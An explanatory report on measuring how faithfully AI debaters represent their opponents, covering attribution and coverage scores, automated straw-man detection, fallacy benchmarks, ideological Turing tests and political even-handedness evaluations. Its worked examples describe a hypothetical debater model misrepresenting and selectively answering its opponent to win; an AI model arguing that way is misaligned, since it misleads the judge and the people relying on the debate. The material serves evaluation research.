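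Thomas found Trevor-Roper right on another charge. Taylor argued that Hitler wanted only the city of Danzig, not Poland. In describing Hitler's speech to his generals in May 1939, Taylor left out the sentence "It is not Danzig that is at stake." Taylor was misrepresented, but he had also used evidence selectively. The two faults need separate scores because Taylor's omission does not make the review's account of his book more accurate.

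Taylor's layout works well for a transcript if the tester chooses the passages and includes any that favour the attacker. In 2015 the Indian campaign group SaveTheInternet.in added colour coding when it accused the country's telecoms regulator of doctoring text from *The Economist*. It used different colours for words it said the regulator had inserted, words the regulator had removed without notice, and industry opinions the regulator had passed off as the magazine's own. Similar colours would help a second reader see what kind of change the first one found.

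### Exact words out of context

Some of the review's most misleading statements used Taylor's own words. Trevor-Roper quoted him as saying that in principle Hitler was "no more wicked and unscrupulous than many other contemporary statesmen". The review left out Taylor's next sentence, "In wicked acts he outdid them all." Trevor-Roper also gave the impression that Taylor considered Hitler's government democratic. Thomas points out that Taylor had used the phrase "solidly democratic" to describe the reasons for Hitler's appointment, which were that he and his allies could control a majority in parliament.

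In *Wrenching from Context*, Walton and Macagno distinguish misquotation, wrenching from context and the straw man. Misquotation changes the opponent's words, while wrenching from context keeps the words but changes their meaning by cutting or replacing the surrounding text. A straw man can use either method or a paraphrase. For example, if Fred says that poverty is one factor that causes crime, Alice can create a straw man without quoting him by replying that he is wrong to call all poor people criminals.

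Two political examples show how cutting a few words can change a quotation's meaning. During the 1996 US election campaign, a Republican press aide quoted Gore as saying that "there is no proven link between smoking and lung cancer". Gore had said those words in an interview, but he was describing what some tobacco company scientists claim, and he went on to say that smoking does cause lung cancer. In March 2003, American media quoted the French president, Jacques Chirac, as saying that "regardless of the circumstances, France will vote 'no'" on war in Iraq. The sentence continued with his reason, that France saw no grounds for war "this evening". Omitting those two words made a statement about France's position that day sound like permanent policy.

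A string-matching program would verify both quotations, so the reader has to check the surrounding words and whose view they report.

When a restatement alters the opponent's words, the checker must decide which changes matter. *Quotations and Presumptions* takes a standard from an American libel case, *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991). Under that standard, an altered quotation counts as false only if the change materially affects the meaning. A journalist had quoted the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson as calling himself "an intellectual gigolo". On tape, he had said that two senior colleagues found him "a private asset but a public liability". A lower court thought the two descriptions amounted to the same thing. The Supreme Court disagreed, because "intellectual gigolo" suggests someone who gives up intellectual integrity for gain.

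Material change is a useful standard for debates too. To apply it, the tester can ask whether the attack would work as well against the original wording as it does against the restatement. If it would, the difference is probably harmless. The answer still depends on judgement, but the question helps the tester focus on changes that help the attacker.

### The test applied to "every ward"

In the dosing debate, A said that alerts probably help on wards with electronic records and that few studies have looked at other wards. B attacked the claim that alerts work on every ward, treating it as A's conclusion. A's words are in the transcript, so the reader can compare them directly with B's restatement.

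B made three changes to A's claim. It replaced "help" with "work", which is trivial. It dropped "probably", which makes A sound surer than it was. It also extended the claim from wards with electronic records to all wards, and only this change makes B's counterexamples effective.

B might try to derive its version by argument from commitment. It would need a general link such as "anyone who says alerts help on one type of ward is committed to saying they help on all types". Both critical questions count against this, so B's version is a straw man. A said in the same speech that few studies have looked at other wards, which is contrary evidence, and wards without electronic records are a likely exception to the link.

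### Turning verdicts into scores

A tester uses the nine steps to judge one attribution at a time. Comparing debaters requires totals, and three seem useful. These are proposals for model debates, although similar counts exist elsewhere.

- **Attribution accuracy** is the number of faithful attributions a debater makes divided by all the attributions it makes.
- **Response coverage** is the number of the opponent's main points that the debater answers divided by all the opponent's main points.
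- **Strongest point answered** is a simple yes or no.

Suppose A makes a longer speech with four main points, listed here from strongest to weakest: five studies found fewer errors on wards with electronic records, alerts catch tenfold overdoses that tired staff overlook, alerts cost little to add to existing software, and nurses at one hospital like the alerts. B's reply attributes five claims to A.

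| B's attribution to A | What A said | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A cites five studies. | Five studies found fewer errors. | Faithful |
| A says alerts cost little to add. | Alerts cost little to add to existing software. | Faithful |
| A says nurses at one hospital like alerts. | Nurses at one hospital like them. | Faithful |
| A claims alerts work on every ward. | Alerts probably help on wards with electronic records. | Exaggerated |
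| A wants software to replace pharmacists. | Nothing on the subject. | Invented |

Three of B's five attributions are faithful, so its attribution accuracy is 60%. B then argues that alerts are expensive to maintain and that one hospital's nurses prove little. It mentions the five studies without saying what is wrong with them, and it ignores the overdoses. Its attack on "every ward" doesn't answer any of A's points, because A doesn't hold that view. B has answered only the two weakest of A's four main points, so its response coverage is 50%.

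Medical researchers have long measured something like attribution accuracy in citations. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, found 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations or references, and defined an error as a reference that does not support the author's claim. An older review, *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (2017), shows that the error rate depends on the denominator. In the 15 studies it analysed, the errors came to 24.1% of the 3,337 references but only 14.5% of the roughly 5,535 quotations. The same problem arises in debates when a debater repeats itself. If B says "every ward" in three rounds, that could count as one false attribution or three. Either count is defensible, but the tester should choose one before scoring.

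The same review classed about 65% of the content errors as major. A single percentage hides differences in severity, because B's exaggeration and its invention lower the score equally. Reporting "three faithful, one exaggerated, one invented" instead of "60%" shows the difference and takes little more space.

### Deciding what counts as an answer

Measuring response coverage requires a list of main points, which the tester should write before reading B's reply. Otherwise the points B answered will tend to look like the main ones.

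*Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) describes a scheme that a tester could adapt. A model judge checks a response against a list of key points on a topic and marks each point as asserted, mentioned only to be refuted, or absent. Coverage is the share of points asserted, so a refuted point counts as missing. In a debate, the tester wants to count a refuted point as answered. A concession with a reason should probably count too, but a bare mention should not, as B's treatment of the five studies shows.

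Some replies address only part of a point. *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) compares sets of summaries and allows a half mark when a main statement is only partly covered. If B had questioned two of A's five studies, a half mark would raise B's coverage from 50% to 62.5%.

The closest existing practice in model debates is in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), which instructs the judge to note "dropped arguments" (claims that received no response) and to consider whether each rebuttal directly addresses the opponent's claim. These checks are part of the judge's reasoning but are not scored separately.

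A prompt in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) tells each debater to state the opponent's "strongest correct point" and either incorporate it or limit its scope. The prompt lets the debater choose the point, so B could appear to comply by conceding a weak one, such as that nurses like alerts. To measure compliance, someone other than B has to rank A's points.

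### Why accuracy alone can't reveal a weak man

If B deleted its two false attributions and changed nothing else, its attribution accuracy would rise to 100%, but its coverage would stay at 50% and A's strongest point would still be unanswered. If B then concluded that the case for alerts had collapsed, it would be attacking a weak man without making any false statement about A. B could also avoid the risk of false attributions by never mentioning A, but then it would have no accuracy score because there would be no attributions to check.

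In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) scored model-written summaries of European Parliament debates speaker by speaker and separated omission from misrepresentation. The summaries represented left-of-centre parties better, and the difference came mainly from omissions, so a check on accuracy alone would have missed most of it. They also warn against measuring general similarity between texts, because a summary that turns a speaker's opposition into support can still score highly. Summarisers are not trying to win, though, so these results are weak evidence of how often debaters omit or misrepresent their opponents' points.

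Low coverage doesn't prove a weak man either, since a debater with 100 words may have room for only one point, so the reader also has to check what the debater concludes from its rebuttal. High coverage is easy to fake with a dismissive sentence about each point. It therefore makes more sense to report the three results side by side than to average them.

### Reopening a verdict

Walton and Macagno treat the result of their test as provisional because a better interpretation of the original may turn up. They describe interpretation as reasoning to the best explanation. The reader compares the interpretations proposed so far, adopts the one that makes the most sense of the words, and asks whether to look for others before concluding.

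Restoring a quotation's context does not always settle what its author meant. Taylor called the Munich settlement of 1938 "a triumph for all that was best and most enlightened in British life", and Trevor-Roper quoted the line against him. Thomas restored the whole paragraph and concluded that Taylor was presumably being bitter, partly because Taylor had elsewhere described Western statesmen as moving in a moral and intellectual fog. That inference is reasonable, but the wording also supports a literal reading.

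Trained readers disagree even about whether one argument attacks or supports another, which is simpler to judge than whether a restatement is accurate. In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026), three coders with expertise in EU politics classified 481 pairs of arguments by whether one attacked the other, supported it or did neither. They agreed 76.6% of the time. Agreement corrected for chance ranged from 0.30 to 0.54, where 1 is perfect, which is usually called fair to moderate. The researchers left measures that compare individual arguments in the speeches with those in the summary to future work, because these require matching similar arguments first. Attribution accuracy and response coverage both depend on such matching.

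Even the "every ward" verdict might change if the debaters had agreed at the start to discuss only hospitals where all wards have electronic records. "Every ward" would then describe the same wards as A's claim, and B's only remaining fault would be dropping "probably". A lenient reader might call that faithful, which would raise B's attribution accuracy from 60% to 80%. Because each disputed verdict moves the score by 20 points when there are only five attributions, two readers should score the transcript separately, and the tester should publish both results with the passages each reader relied on.

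## Automating the search for misrepresentation

Two readers can check B's five attributions in a few minutes, but a tester who runs several hundred debates may have thousands to check. A program can check them first and leave the hard cases to people. The pipeline below automates the main comparisons of the nine-step test. It is a proposal for model debates, built from parts that researchers have tried on other kinds of text.

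### A five-step pipeline

1. Extract the attributions. A model reads each turn and lists every statement about what the opponent said or holds. It should easily find "my opponent claims alerts work on every ward". It is more likely to miss an attribution that a reply only implies, as when the alcohol industry's representative argued against a demand that nobody had made.
2. Retrieve the matching passage. The program searches the opponent's earlier turns for the words that the attribution could describe. It may return a similar sentence on a different point, or a claim that the opponent has since withdrawn. If it finds nothing, a fair summary of several passages can look like an invention.
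3. Test whether each text implies the other. The usual mistake here is to overlook small words such as "probably", "few" and "only", which often carry the whole difference.
4. Label the distortion. B's restatement both widens A's claim and drops a hedge, so a program that must choose one label will lose one of the faults.
5. Send doubtful cases to a person. A case is doubtful if repeated runs disagree, if several passages could match, or if the original is ambiguous. Models can also be confidently wrong, so the person should see a random sample of the other cases too.

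The third step needs both directions because each catches a different change:

| Restatement of A | Does it imply what A said? | Does what A said imply it? | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts probably reduce errors on wards with electronic records. | Yes | Yes | Faithful |
| Alerts work on every ward. | Yes | No | Exaggerated |
| A cites a favourable study. | No | Yes | Incomplete |
| A wants software to replace pharmacists. | No | No | Invented |

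An incomplete restatement may be harmless or part of a weak man. The implication test gives the same result in both cases, so the program also has to look at what B concludes.

### Why ordinary fallacy classifiers fit badly

Many existing programs read a passage and name the fallacy in it. This can work for a slippery slope, because the passage contains the whole chain of predicted disasters, but it can't work for a straw man, because the original argument is somewhere else. Suppose B writes, "My opponent claims alerts work on every ward, but two studies found more errors." This is a straw man if A made a more hedged claim, but an accurate report of A's claim if A did say "every ward". A classifier that sees only B's sentence can't distinguish the two cases.

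*ArgBench* (2026), a set of argument-analysis tests for language models, reproduces the reasoning of a model faced with this problem. The model is choosing a fallacy label for a short isolated text. It considers the "fallacy of extension", attacking an exaggerated version of an opponent's position, but has no opponent's statement to compare with the text.

The older benchmarks contain few or no straw men. In *MAFALDA*, Helwe, Calamai and colleagues (2023) labelled 200 texts from online discussions, quizzes, climate news and American political debates with 23 types of fallacy. Their template for a straw man rightly has separate places for the original claim and the distorted one. But in their example, the reader learns the original claim only from the person attacking it, who reports that a man wants better internet security and adds that "his panic about hackers is overblown".

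Only 13 passages in *MAFALDA*'s 200 texts carry the straw-man label. GPT-3.5 applied it six times, while Falcon, the weakest model, applied it 135 times. The usual score in this field is F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of real cases flagged) and runs from 0 to 1. GPT-3.5's F1 for naming the right type of fallacy was 0.138, averaged over all types. *MAFALDA*'s score tables give no separate F1 for straw men.

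The human results remain more relevant than the model's. Four volunteers labelled 20 of the texts and scored 0.186 on average, compared with 0.034 for GPT-3.5 on the same texts. Those texts contained three straw men according to the benchmark's labels. One volunteer used the straw man label twice, another used it five times, and the other two never used it.

For *CoCoLoFA*, Yeh, Wan and Huang (2024) paid 143 crowd workers to write comments on news articles with help from GPT-4. Most of the comments had to contain an assigned fallacy. They then trained BERT, a small language model, on these comments, and it detected fallacies with an F1 of 0.86. The score doesn't measure detection of straw men, which are not among the dataset's eight fallacy types. Even a program that flagged every comment would have scored about 0.75, because 481 of the 798 test comments were fallacious.

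Classifiers with high scores can also tend to flag sound arguments. In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) argue that classifiers learn to recognise a type of argument rather than its misuse. For example, an appeal to a talk-show host about the climate is fallacious, but an appeal to a climatologist can be sound. Benchmarks seldom include the sound version. Among 183 items that four benchmarks had labelled as free of fallacy, two annotators found only three sound arguments of a type that can also be used fallaciously.

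Singh and colleagues therefore had a model write the missing arguments. A classifier trained on CoCoLoFA wrongly flagged 16.6% of that dataset's own sound comments but 58.9% of the new ones. Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, wrongly flagged 24.1% and 37.6%. But when prompted only to decide whether an argument was fallacious, without naming the type, Sonnet 5 flagged the new arguments less often than the old ones.

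This study's eight types did not include straw men either, but a straw-man detector could easily go wrong in the same way. If most of its training examples of distortion begin with "so you're saying", it may learn to flag that phrase even when the restatement that follows is faithful.

### Resisting a straw man and recognising one

*Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) does give separate scores for straw men, but for a different ability. Its benchmark, LoFa, tests whether a model that can answer a factual question correctly can be persuaded to give a wrong answer. After the model answers the question, it is given a false claim without any supporting argument. If it withstands the claim, it is given up to three arguments for the same falsehood, all using the same type of fallacy, and answers again after each. Its resistance is the share of these trials in which it has still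 not given a wrong answer after the third argument.

On one of the four question sets, resistance to straw men was 21.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, 61.5% for GPT-4 and 86.5% for DeepSeek-V3. Llama-3.1-8B reached 56.6% on another set, so the results depend heavily on the choice of questions. All of these models are now old.

The straw men in LoFa distort scientific principles rather than another debater's words. A model can also keep its answer without detecting the distortion, because it has high confidence in that answer. The benchmark is therefore more useful for choosing a judge that resists straw men than for choosing a detector.

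### Checking reviewers against the paper

Academic peer review is a closer parallel. A reviewer who attacks a paper for something it doesn't say is doing much the same as B, and anyone can check the paper. In *ReviewScore*, Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025) call a review point "misinformed" if it is a question the paper already answers, or a criticism that is incorrect or rests on an incorrect premise.

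Fifteen graduate students labelled 657 review points on 40 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with three students on each paper. They found 26.4% of the questions and 15.2% of the criticisms misinformed. Even after they had rechecked the points on which they differed most, their agreement was only moderate, with a chance-corrected median of 0.489 across the groups.

Eight language models then judged the same points. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.48, and their chance-corrected agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.26 to 0.38. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers deliberately excluded reasoning models, so current systems may do considerably better. But if trained readers disagree this much, better models won't make the labels more certain.

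The design is worth copying for another reason. When GPT-5 judged each critical argument as a whole, its F1 was 0.218. When it judged the premises one by one, and an argument counted as misinformed if any premise was false, its F1 rose to 0.481. B's attack on A would split into three premises:

- A claims that alerts work on every ward.
- Two studies found more errors with alerts.
- A claim about every ward fails if there is one counterexample.

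The second and third are true, which makes the whole attack sound reasonable. The false one is easier to spot alone.

A detector may also do better if it can see how the target of the criticism responded. Showing Claude Sonnet 4 the paper authors' reply raised its F1 on arguments from 0.403 to 0.493. On criticisms without supporting reasons, however, its F1 fell from 0.222 to 0.125, and *ReviewScore* attributes the lack of benefit there to the authors' bias. In a debate, the opponent's next turn can serve as the reply. A debater who protests about a misquotation helps the detector find it, but the debater also has a reason to protest about accurate restatements that hurt its case. Running the detector with and without that turn would show how much its results depend on the protest.

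*ReviewScore* counts a premise as false whether it misdescribes the paper or gets an outside fact wrong. To use this method on debates, the tester would have to count only premises that misdescribe what the opponent said, and check them against the transcript up to the attack instead of a paper. In the dosing debate, that count would include the premise about A but not the premise about two studies, which belongs in a fact check.

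### When the checker distorts the argument

Splitting an argument into premises means rewriting it, which can introduce the kind of distortion the tester is looking for. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) tried the reconstruction program from *ReviewScore* on a wider range of arguments. By GPT-5.2's assessment, 44.2% of the reconstructions contained inaccurate premises, 20.0% left out essential ones and 48.3% included unnecessary ones. Some premises were too general. For example, "This medicine reduces cold symptoms" might become "All medicines reduce cold symptoms", which is the same kind of change as B's "every ward".

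The improved program works in a loop:

1. A model looks for fallacies in the argument.
2. It lists the premises, including unstated ones, and the conclusion.
3. It translates the list into formal logic.
4. A logic solver checks that the conclusion follows and removes any premises that the proof doesn't need. The program skips this check for arguments with formal fallacies, whose conclusions don't follow.
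5. The model translates the result back into English.
6. A judge model checks the reconstruction for accuracy, completeness and parsimony, which means the absence of needless premises. If it fails, the judge's comments go back to step 2.

One worked example concerns the argument that a society that allows contraception should allow abortion, because both prevent the development of a potential human being. The first reconstruction contained a rule about anything with this effect. The judge objected that the rule would also cover celibacy, which the original argument clearly did not intend. The second reconstruction compared only contraception and abortion, and it passed.

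The study uses two standards of faithfulness. Inside the loop, the judge is instructed to prefer "the strongest sensible reading of ambiguous passages", which is a form of charity. Finished reconstructions are compared under a separate rubric, which penalises distortion and also treats "artificially strengthening weak or fallacious reasoning" as misrepresentation. Under this rubric, the judge is instructed not to reward a reconstruction for fixing the original.

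A debate tester needs the second standard. If A's argument has a gap and B describes it correctly, a charitable checker might fill the gap before comparing the two texts, and then flag B's description as a misrepresentation.

To check the rubric's results, a human expert reviewed 120 of the model judge's decisions and agreed with 89.2% of them. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single expert who was marking decisions the model had already made. The judge was also choosing the more faithful of two reconstructions, which is probably easier than deciding whether a single restatement is faithful enough. For debates, several readers would have to label individual attributions without seeing the model's answers. In debates, completeness should also count only when B claims to be summarising A's whole case, since B may legitimately restate just one of A's points.

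Most testers could probably do without the logic solver. Excluding ties, GPT-5.2 with an ordinary prompt won 48.8% of its faithfulness comparisons with the full program. The program's clear advantage was logical validity, which it achieved 100% of the time, compared with 80.8% for GPT-5.2. But a straw-man detector needs an accurate account of what A said, whether or not A's conclusion follows. An ordinary prompt with the strict rubric therefore seems a reasonable place to start.

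### Planted distortions and natural cases

To measure how well a detector works, the tester needs attributions already known to be faithful or distorted. The easiest way to get distorted ones is to change faithful restatements from a transcript in one known way, for example by widening the scope, dropping a hedge or reducing five studies to one. The test set should also contain faithful restatements followed by attacks as hostile as those that follow the distorted ones, so that the detector can't succeed by reacting to tone.

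Singh and colleagues wrote their test arguments from scratch, because an edited item keeps much of the original fallacy's wording and a classifier may react to that wording. A straw-man test could use edited items to identify exactly which changes a detector misses, and newly written restatements to check whether it handles ordinary paraphrase.

Planted items also need checking. Singh and colleagues had one company's model write the arguments and another company's model check them. The second model rejected 128 of the 783 sound arguments written for the CoCoLoFA test. Human annotators then confirmed as sound 67 of 72 arguments that had passed, including some from a second dataset. To test the annotators' attention, the researchers hid eight known fallacies among the items, and each annotator caught six or seven.

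Planted distortions may be easier to detect than natural ones. A writer asked for a straw man will tend to produce a textbook case, whereas a debater who wants to win has good reason to stay close to the original. The results of Yeh and colleagues suggest that the gap can be large. The BERT model that scored 0.86 on comments written to order scored 0.53 on 500 real comments from *The New York Times*, or 0.28 if fallacies outside the dataset's eight types don't count. GPT-4o had the best scores on the real comments, with 0.61 and 0.34 respectively.

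Planting probably doesn't explain the whole difference. A single expert labelled the real comments, and when two experts labelled a sample of the written ones, their chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.47. They disagreed mostly about whether a comment was fallacious at all.

Adding a distortion after a debate has ended can also make it artificially hard to detect, or easy to detect for the wrong reason. If the tester edits B's restatement of A's claim, A's next turn will still answer the original restatement. A detector that relies on A's protests may miss the distortion, and one that notices the mismatch between B's edited turn and A's reply may catch it without comparing the restatement with A's claim. It is better to plant the distortion while the debate is running and let A reply to it.

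Natural cases come from untouched transcripts. The tester samples attributions, including some that the detector passed, and two readers label them without seeing the detector's output. This takes a lot of labeling. If 5% of attributions are distorted, the readers have to label about 1,000 to find 50. Even if the detector catches 40 of those 50, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 67% to 89%. It therefore makes sense to use planted cases while developing the detector and natural ones for the accuracy figures that the tester publishes.

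### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a detector finds 80% of distorted attributions and wrongly flags 10% of faithful ones. If 50 of 1,000 attributions are distorted, it correctly flags 40 and wrongly flags 95. Only about 30% of its 135 flags are right.

The same detector looks much better where distortions are more common:

| Distorted attributions per 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
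|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 150 | 120 | 85 | 59% |
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |

The middle row is close to the share of misinformed criticisms in *ReviewScore*. The last row corresponds to a test set with equal numbers of planted distortions and faithful restatements. A tester who saw only the last row might expect about nine in ten flags to be right in real debates, then find that only three in ten are.

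The flags still save work, because a person can check 135 attributions instead of 1,000 and find 40 of the 50 distortions. But unchecked flags are poor evidence against a debater, since a debater that made 200 faithful attributions would still get about 20 flags.

When distortions are rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of flags that are correct more than finding the remaining distortions does. If the detector in the first row found all 50 distortions, that share would rise only to 34%. If it still found 40 but wrongly flagged 2% of faithful attributions instead of 10%, the share would be 68%.

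A tester who only wants to know how common distortion is can correct the share of attributions flagged without checking every flag. The tester subtracts the false-alarm rate from that share, then divides the result by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. In the example, (13.5% − 10%) ÷ (80% − 10%) gives the true figure of 5%.

However, this correction is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. If the rate on these transcripts were 12%, the same 135 flags would imply that only about 2% of attributions were distorted. Singh and colleagues found that false-alarm rates can change by far more than two points with the type of argument and the wording of the prompt. The tester should therefore measure the rate on natural attributions from the same kind of debate, using the same prompt.

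## Asking whether the other side would accept the account

Besides having an outside reader compare a restatement with the original, a tester can ask the people or models whose view it restates whether they accept it. If B's account of the case for alerts is fair, both A and people who favour alerts should recognise it. A may answer differently from the others, because its position may be unusual and it has a stake in the answer.

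### Caplan's test

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test in a 2011 Econlib post. Paul Krugman, another economist, had said in an interview that liberals can explain conservative views but conservatives can't explain liberal ones. Caplan, a libertarian, thought this should be measurable. He suggested joining a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would take the same test among five libertarians, and Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman.

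A voter guessing at random would pick Caplan one time in six, so if about 17% of voters picked him, they could not tell him from the real liberals.

The test only works if readers don't know who the imitator is. The legal scholar Ilya Somin published an imitation of liberal arguments soon after Caplan's post, and more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. He noted in *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011) that they knew beforehand he was a libertarian and were on their guard.

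### Running and scoring a blind version

In a blind version, the tester mixes genuine statements with imitations and hides who wrote which. Readers who hold the view then either guess which statements are genuine or say how much they agree with each one.

Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes an experiment of the first kind, with data from 2019. The researchers asked 902 American partisans to write at least 100 words explaining why they were a Democrat or a Republican. Half had to pretend to belong to the other party. Another 746 partisans each read 16 statements and guessed which were real. Writers and readers could both earn bonuses for success. Readers did no better than chance, even on statements presented as coming from their own party.

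Readers also answered "real" too often, so a tester who counted only the imitations that passed would overrate the imitators. The score has to compare the shares of imitations and genuine statements that readers accept. The researchers used a standard measure called d-prime, which is zero when the two shares are equal. If readers accepted 80% of genuine statements and 50% of imitations, d-prime would be about 0.84.

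An imitation can pass because readers miss a real difference. One statistical model sorted the same statements correctly about 70% of the time. The format was also easier for the writers than Caplan's, since nobody could ask them questions. Experimental History mentions a study by Mike Yeomans in which people imitated supporters and opponents of Obamacare badly, so the result may depend on the issue or the task.

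### How well people state views they oppose

The second method, asking the other side whether it agrees with the account, goes back at least to 1972. Econlib describes an experiment by Dawes, Singer and Lemons with students who were hawks or doves on the Vietnam War. Each group rejected statements the other side had written to imitate its views more often than genuine statements by its own members.

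*The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, *Cognitive Science*, 2025) used the same approach on a larger scale, covering veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Six hundred writers, 100 from each side of each topic, each gave three reasons that someone on their own side might offer and three that someone on the other side might offer. Another 1,200 people then rated their agreement with the reasons from 1 to 7, without knowing which side the writers were on. Ten people from each side rated each reason.

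The researchers set two standards for a pass before collecting the data. Under the absolute standard, someone who held the view had to answer "agree" or "strongly agree". Under the relative standard, the rating had to reach the average for genuine reasons, rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Writer | View imitated | Absolute pass rate | Relative pass rate | Average rating of imitations | Average rating of genuine reasons |
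|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | Not vegan | 32% | 71% | 4.46 | 4.49 |
| Not vegan | Vegan | 71% | 71% | 5.81 | 6.00 |
| For vaccines | Against | 49% | 54% | 5.00 | 5.57 |
| Against vaccines | For | 54% | 54% | 5.21 | 5.96 |
| Leave | Remain | 46% | 64% | 4.88 | 5.12 |
| Remain | Leave | 44% | 66% | 4.97 | 5.23 |

By the absolute standard, vegans look much worse than non-vegans at giving the other side's reasons. But the non-vegans rated even their own side's reasons only 4.49 on average. That rounds to 4, which means "neither agree nor disagree", so an imitation could pass the relative standard without any non-vegan agreeing with it. A tester who copies this design should also collect ratings of genuine statements and report the average ratings beside the pass rates. The imitations' average ratings were close to those of the genuine reasons on the topics of veganism and Brexit, but further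 below them on vaccines.

The pass rates are also based on edited text. To keep the raters blind, the researchers put every reason into the first person and removed insults. One writer had called vaccine refusers "idiots" for thinking they would become magnetic, but the raters saw only a plain statement of that belief. Removing the insults made sense for measuring understanding, but in a debate the insults might be part of the distortion.

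The writers had no reason to distort the other side, but a debater does. B might state the case for alerts very well when asked to imitate a supporter, then tell the judge that A claims alerts work on every ward. The test measures whether B can represent the view, but only B's actual speeches can show whether it does so when it is trying to win.

### The typical version of a view

The main objection to the ideological Turing test is that it rewards the typical version of a view. An imitator does best by giving the reasons most holders would give, in the words they would use. Success can therefore depend on vocabulary and aggressive rhetoric, neither of which makes an argument better. In another Econlib (2011) post, Caplan listed some questions he expected to fail, including those that require familiarity with a group's current vocabulary. He thought he might find it easier to imitate a liberal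 from the 1930s. Somin suspected that his own attempt suffered because he left out much of the aggressive rhetoric readers expected.

Brand and colleagues deliberately asked what the other side would typically say rather than what its best reason was, because they think open-mindedness lies in knowing the range of reasons people hold. This choice is reasonable if the aim is to measure how well people understand a group.

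In a debate, the larger problem is that the typical version of a view may not be the opponent's version. Suppose most supporters of dosing alerts believe that alerts work on every ward. They would accept B's sentence as their own view, so B would pass even though A said something narrower. The strongest version of the case could fail the same test if supporters had never heard it put that way.

### What a recognisable account can leave out

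An account can also be recognisable and still omit most of what people on that side argue. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by people and by five language models on the same questions. The larger of its two collections had 1,039 human responses to 195 debates in *The New York Times*. An essay's main argument counted as unique if no other essay in the comparison group made substantially the same one. By this measure, 65.3% of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'.

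That gap is probably wider because the newspaper invited its contributors, presumably with some eye to variety, and because the researchers used one representative argument per model, which hides variation among a model's own answers. But the design alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. In longer essays from *Boston Review*, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%.

In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued something similar, while others argued that standards of hygiene vary between cultures or that religious purification is a search for the sacred. Across the newspaper debates, 77% of the models' main arguments matched at least one human argument, so someone on that side would probably have recognised those arguments.

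Asking the models for varied answers helped, but a typical model still covered only about half of the distinct human arguments. All five models together covered 73.9%. They covered 98.1% of the arguments that several people made, but only 67.8% of those that one person made. Kim and colleagues also gave the models a human writer's main argument, biography and tone, and asked for an essay from that writer's perspective. The models' supporting reasons still overlapped more than people's did.

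A debater that summarises its opponent could easily make the same substitution. It might turn A's point that alerts catch tenfold overdoses that tired staff overlook into "alerts improve patient safety". Supporters would agree with that sentence, and A would find it hard to call it false, but the judge would no longer hear A's actual argument. A tester can detect the omission by scoring the summary against a list of A's points.

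### Matched requests from opposing sides

If a model flattens both sides of a question equally, a comparison between the two sides won't reveal it. This is one limit of the paired-prompt evaluation in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). The AI company lists passing the ideological Turing test among its aims for its Claude models, but the evaluation doesn't ask liberals or conservatives whether they recognise their views. It sends a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives, and another model grades the pair of answers on three criteria:

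- **Even-handedness** is whether both answers are helpful, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.
- **Opposing perspectives** is whether the answers acknowledge the other side, for example with caveats or counterarguments.
- **Refusals** is whether the model declines to help.

The first published comparison, from November 2025, used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing perspectives in only 46% of its answers, the highest rate reported. A model can therefore be even-handed by writing two equally one-sided essays. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

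Newer models score about as well or better. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The newest figure is 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, could not find the number of pairs, the grader or a margin of error for the result.

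The site also ran its own test, in which a judge model from outside Anthropic rated Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. This is weak evidence about the 99% figure, because the test had a different design and a result of 34 out of 36 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 82% to 98%. With scores this high, the evaluation can barely distinguish one good model from another.

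### When graders disagree about balance

In the November 2025 comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the main grader. GPT-5 graded a sample as a check, and the two agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Most pairs pass, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them.

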